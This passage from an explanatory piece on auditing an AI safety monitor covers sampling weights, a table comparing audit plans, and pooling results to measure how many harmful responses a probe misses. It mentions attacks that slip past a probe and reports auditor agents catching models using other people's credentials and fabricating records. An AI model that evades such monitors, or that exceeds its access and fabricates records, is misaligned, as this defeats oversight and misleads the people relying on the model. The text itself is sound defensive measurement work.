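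The finds then need weights, or the estimate will be wrong. If the audit covers 20% of the first group and 4% of the second, each confirmed find represents 5 responses in the first group and 25 in the second. One find in each group would give an estimated total of 30, or about 32 after correcting for L's 5% miss rate.

The table compares three plans that use similar amounts of compute. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of how far it typically falls from the true figure of 50.

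| Share audited near the threshold | Share audited elsewhere | Harmful responses found, on average | Typical error in estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.4 | 32 |
| 20% | 4% | 6.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 14.7 | 29 |

The third plan turns up the most harmful responses but gives a less accurate estimate of the total than the second. It samples so little of the low-scoring traffic that each harmful response found there counts as 40 in the estimate, so finding one more or one fewer changes the total a lot. The third plan is better for an operator who mainly wants new attacks to train on, and the second is better for one who wants to know P's coverage.

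The estimate of total harmful responses is most accurate when each group's sampling rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the fraction of its responses that are harmful. Harm is about 27 times as common near the threshold here, so the sampling rate there should be about five times as high. The operator won't know these fractions at first, but can start with equal rates and adjust them as it finds more harmful responses.

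The audit rate for low-scoring traffic should never be zero. An audit that covers only scores near the threshold could miss a failure like the one in Google DeepMind's study, where long attacks barely raised the averaging probe's score. The choice of requests within each group also has to be random and unpredictable, so that attackers can't tell which ones won't be reviewed.

### Pooling results over time

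An operator can estimate the number of misses more accurately by pooling audits from several periods, because the combined audits find more harmful responses. Over ten million responses, a 5% audit with L finds about 24 harmful ones, and the typical error in the estimate falls from 63% to 20%. Pooling spreads the work over a longer time but doesn't reduce the compute needed for a given accuracy, because accuracy depends on the total number of responses reviewed.

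OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also warns that changes in users, tasks and settings make it harder to compare models. Audits that pool results over time have the same problem, because the older results may not reflect current traffic.

Suppose P works normally for nine million responses and its coverage then falls to 20% for the next million. The pooled audit would estimate its coverage at about 87.5% on average, which would suggest a slightly weak screen rather than one that has just failed. The operator should keep two counts, a long one to estimate the usual miss rate and a short one to detect changes. The long count must restart whenever the operator replaces the probe or changes its threshold.

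Some failures are too rare to show up in either count. OpenAI looks for them with auditor agents, which use considerable compute to change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can find a failure that random sampling would take years to reach, but it can't show how often the failure happens in real use, because the agents choose the situations most likely to produce it.
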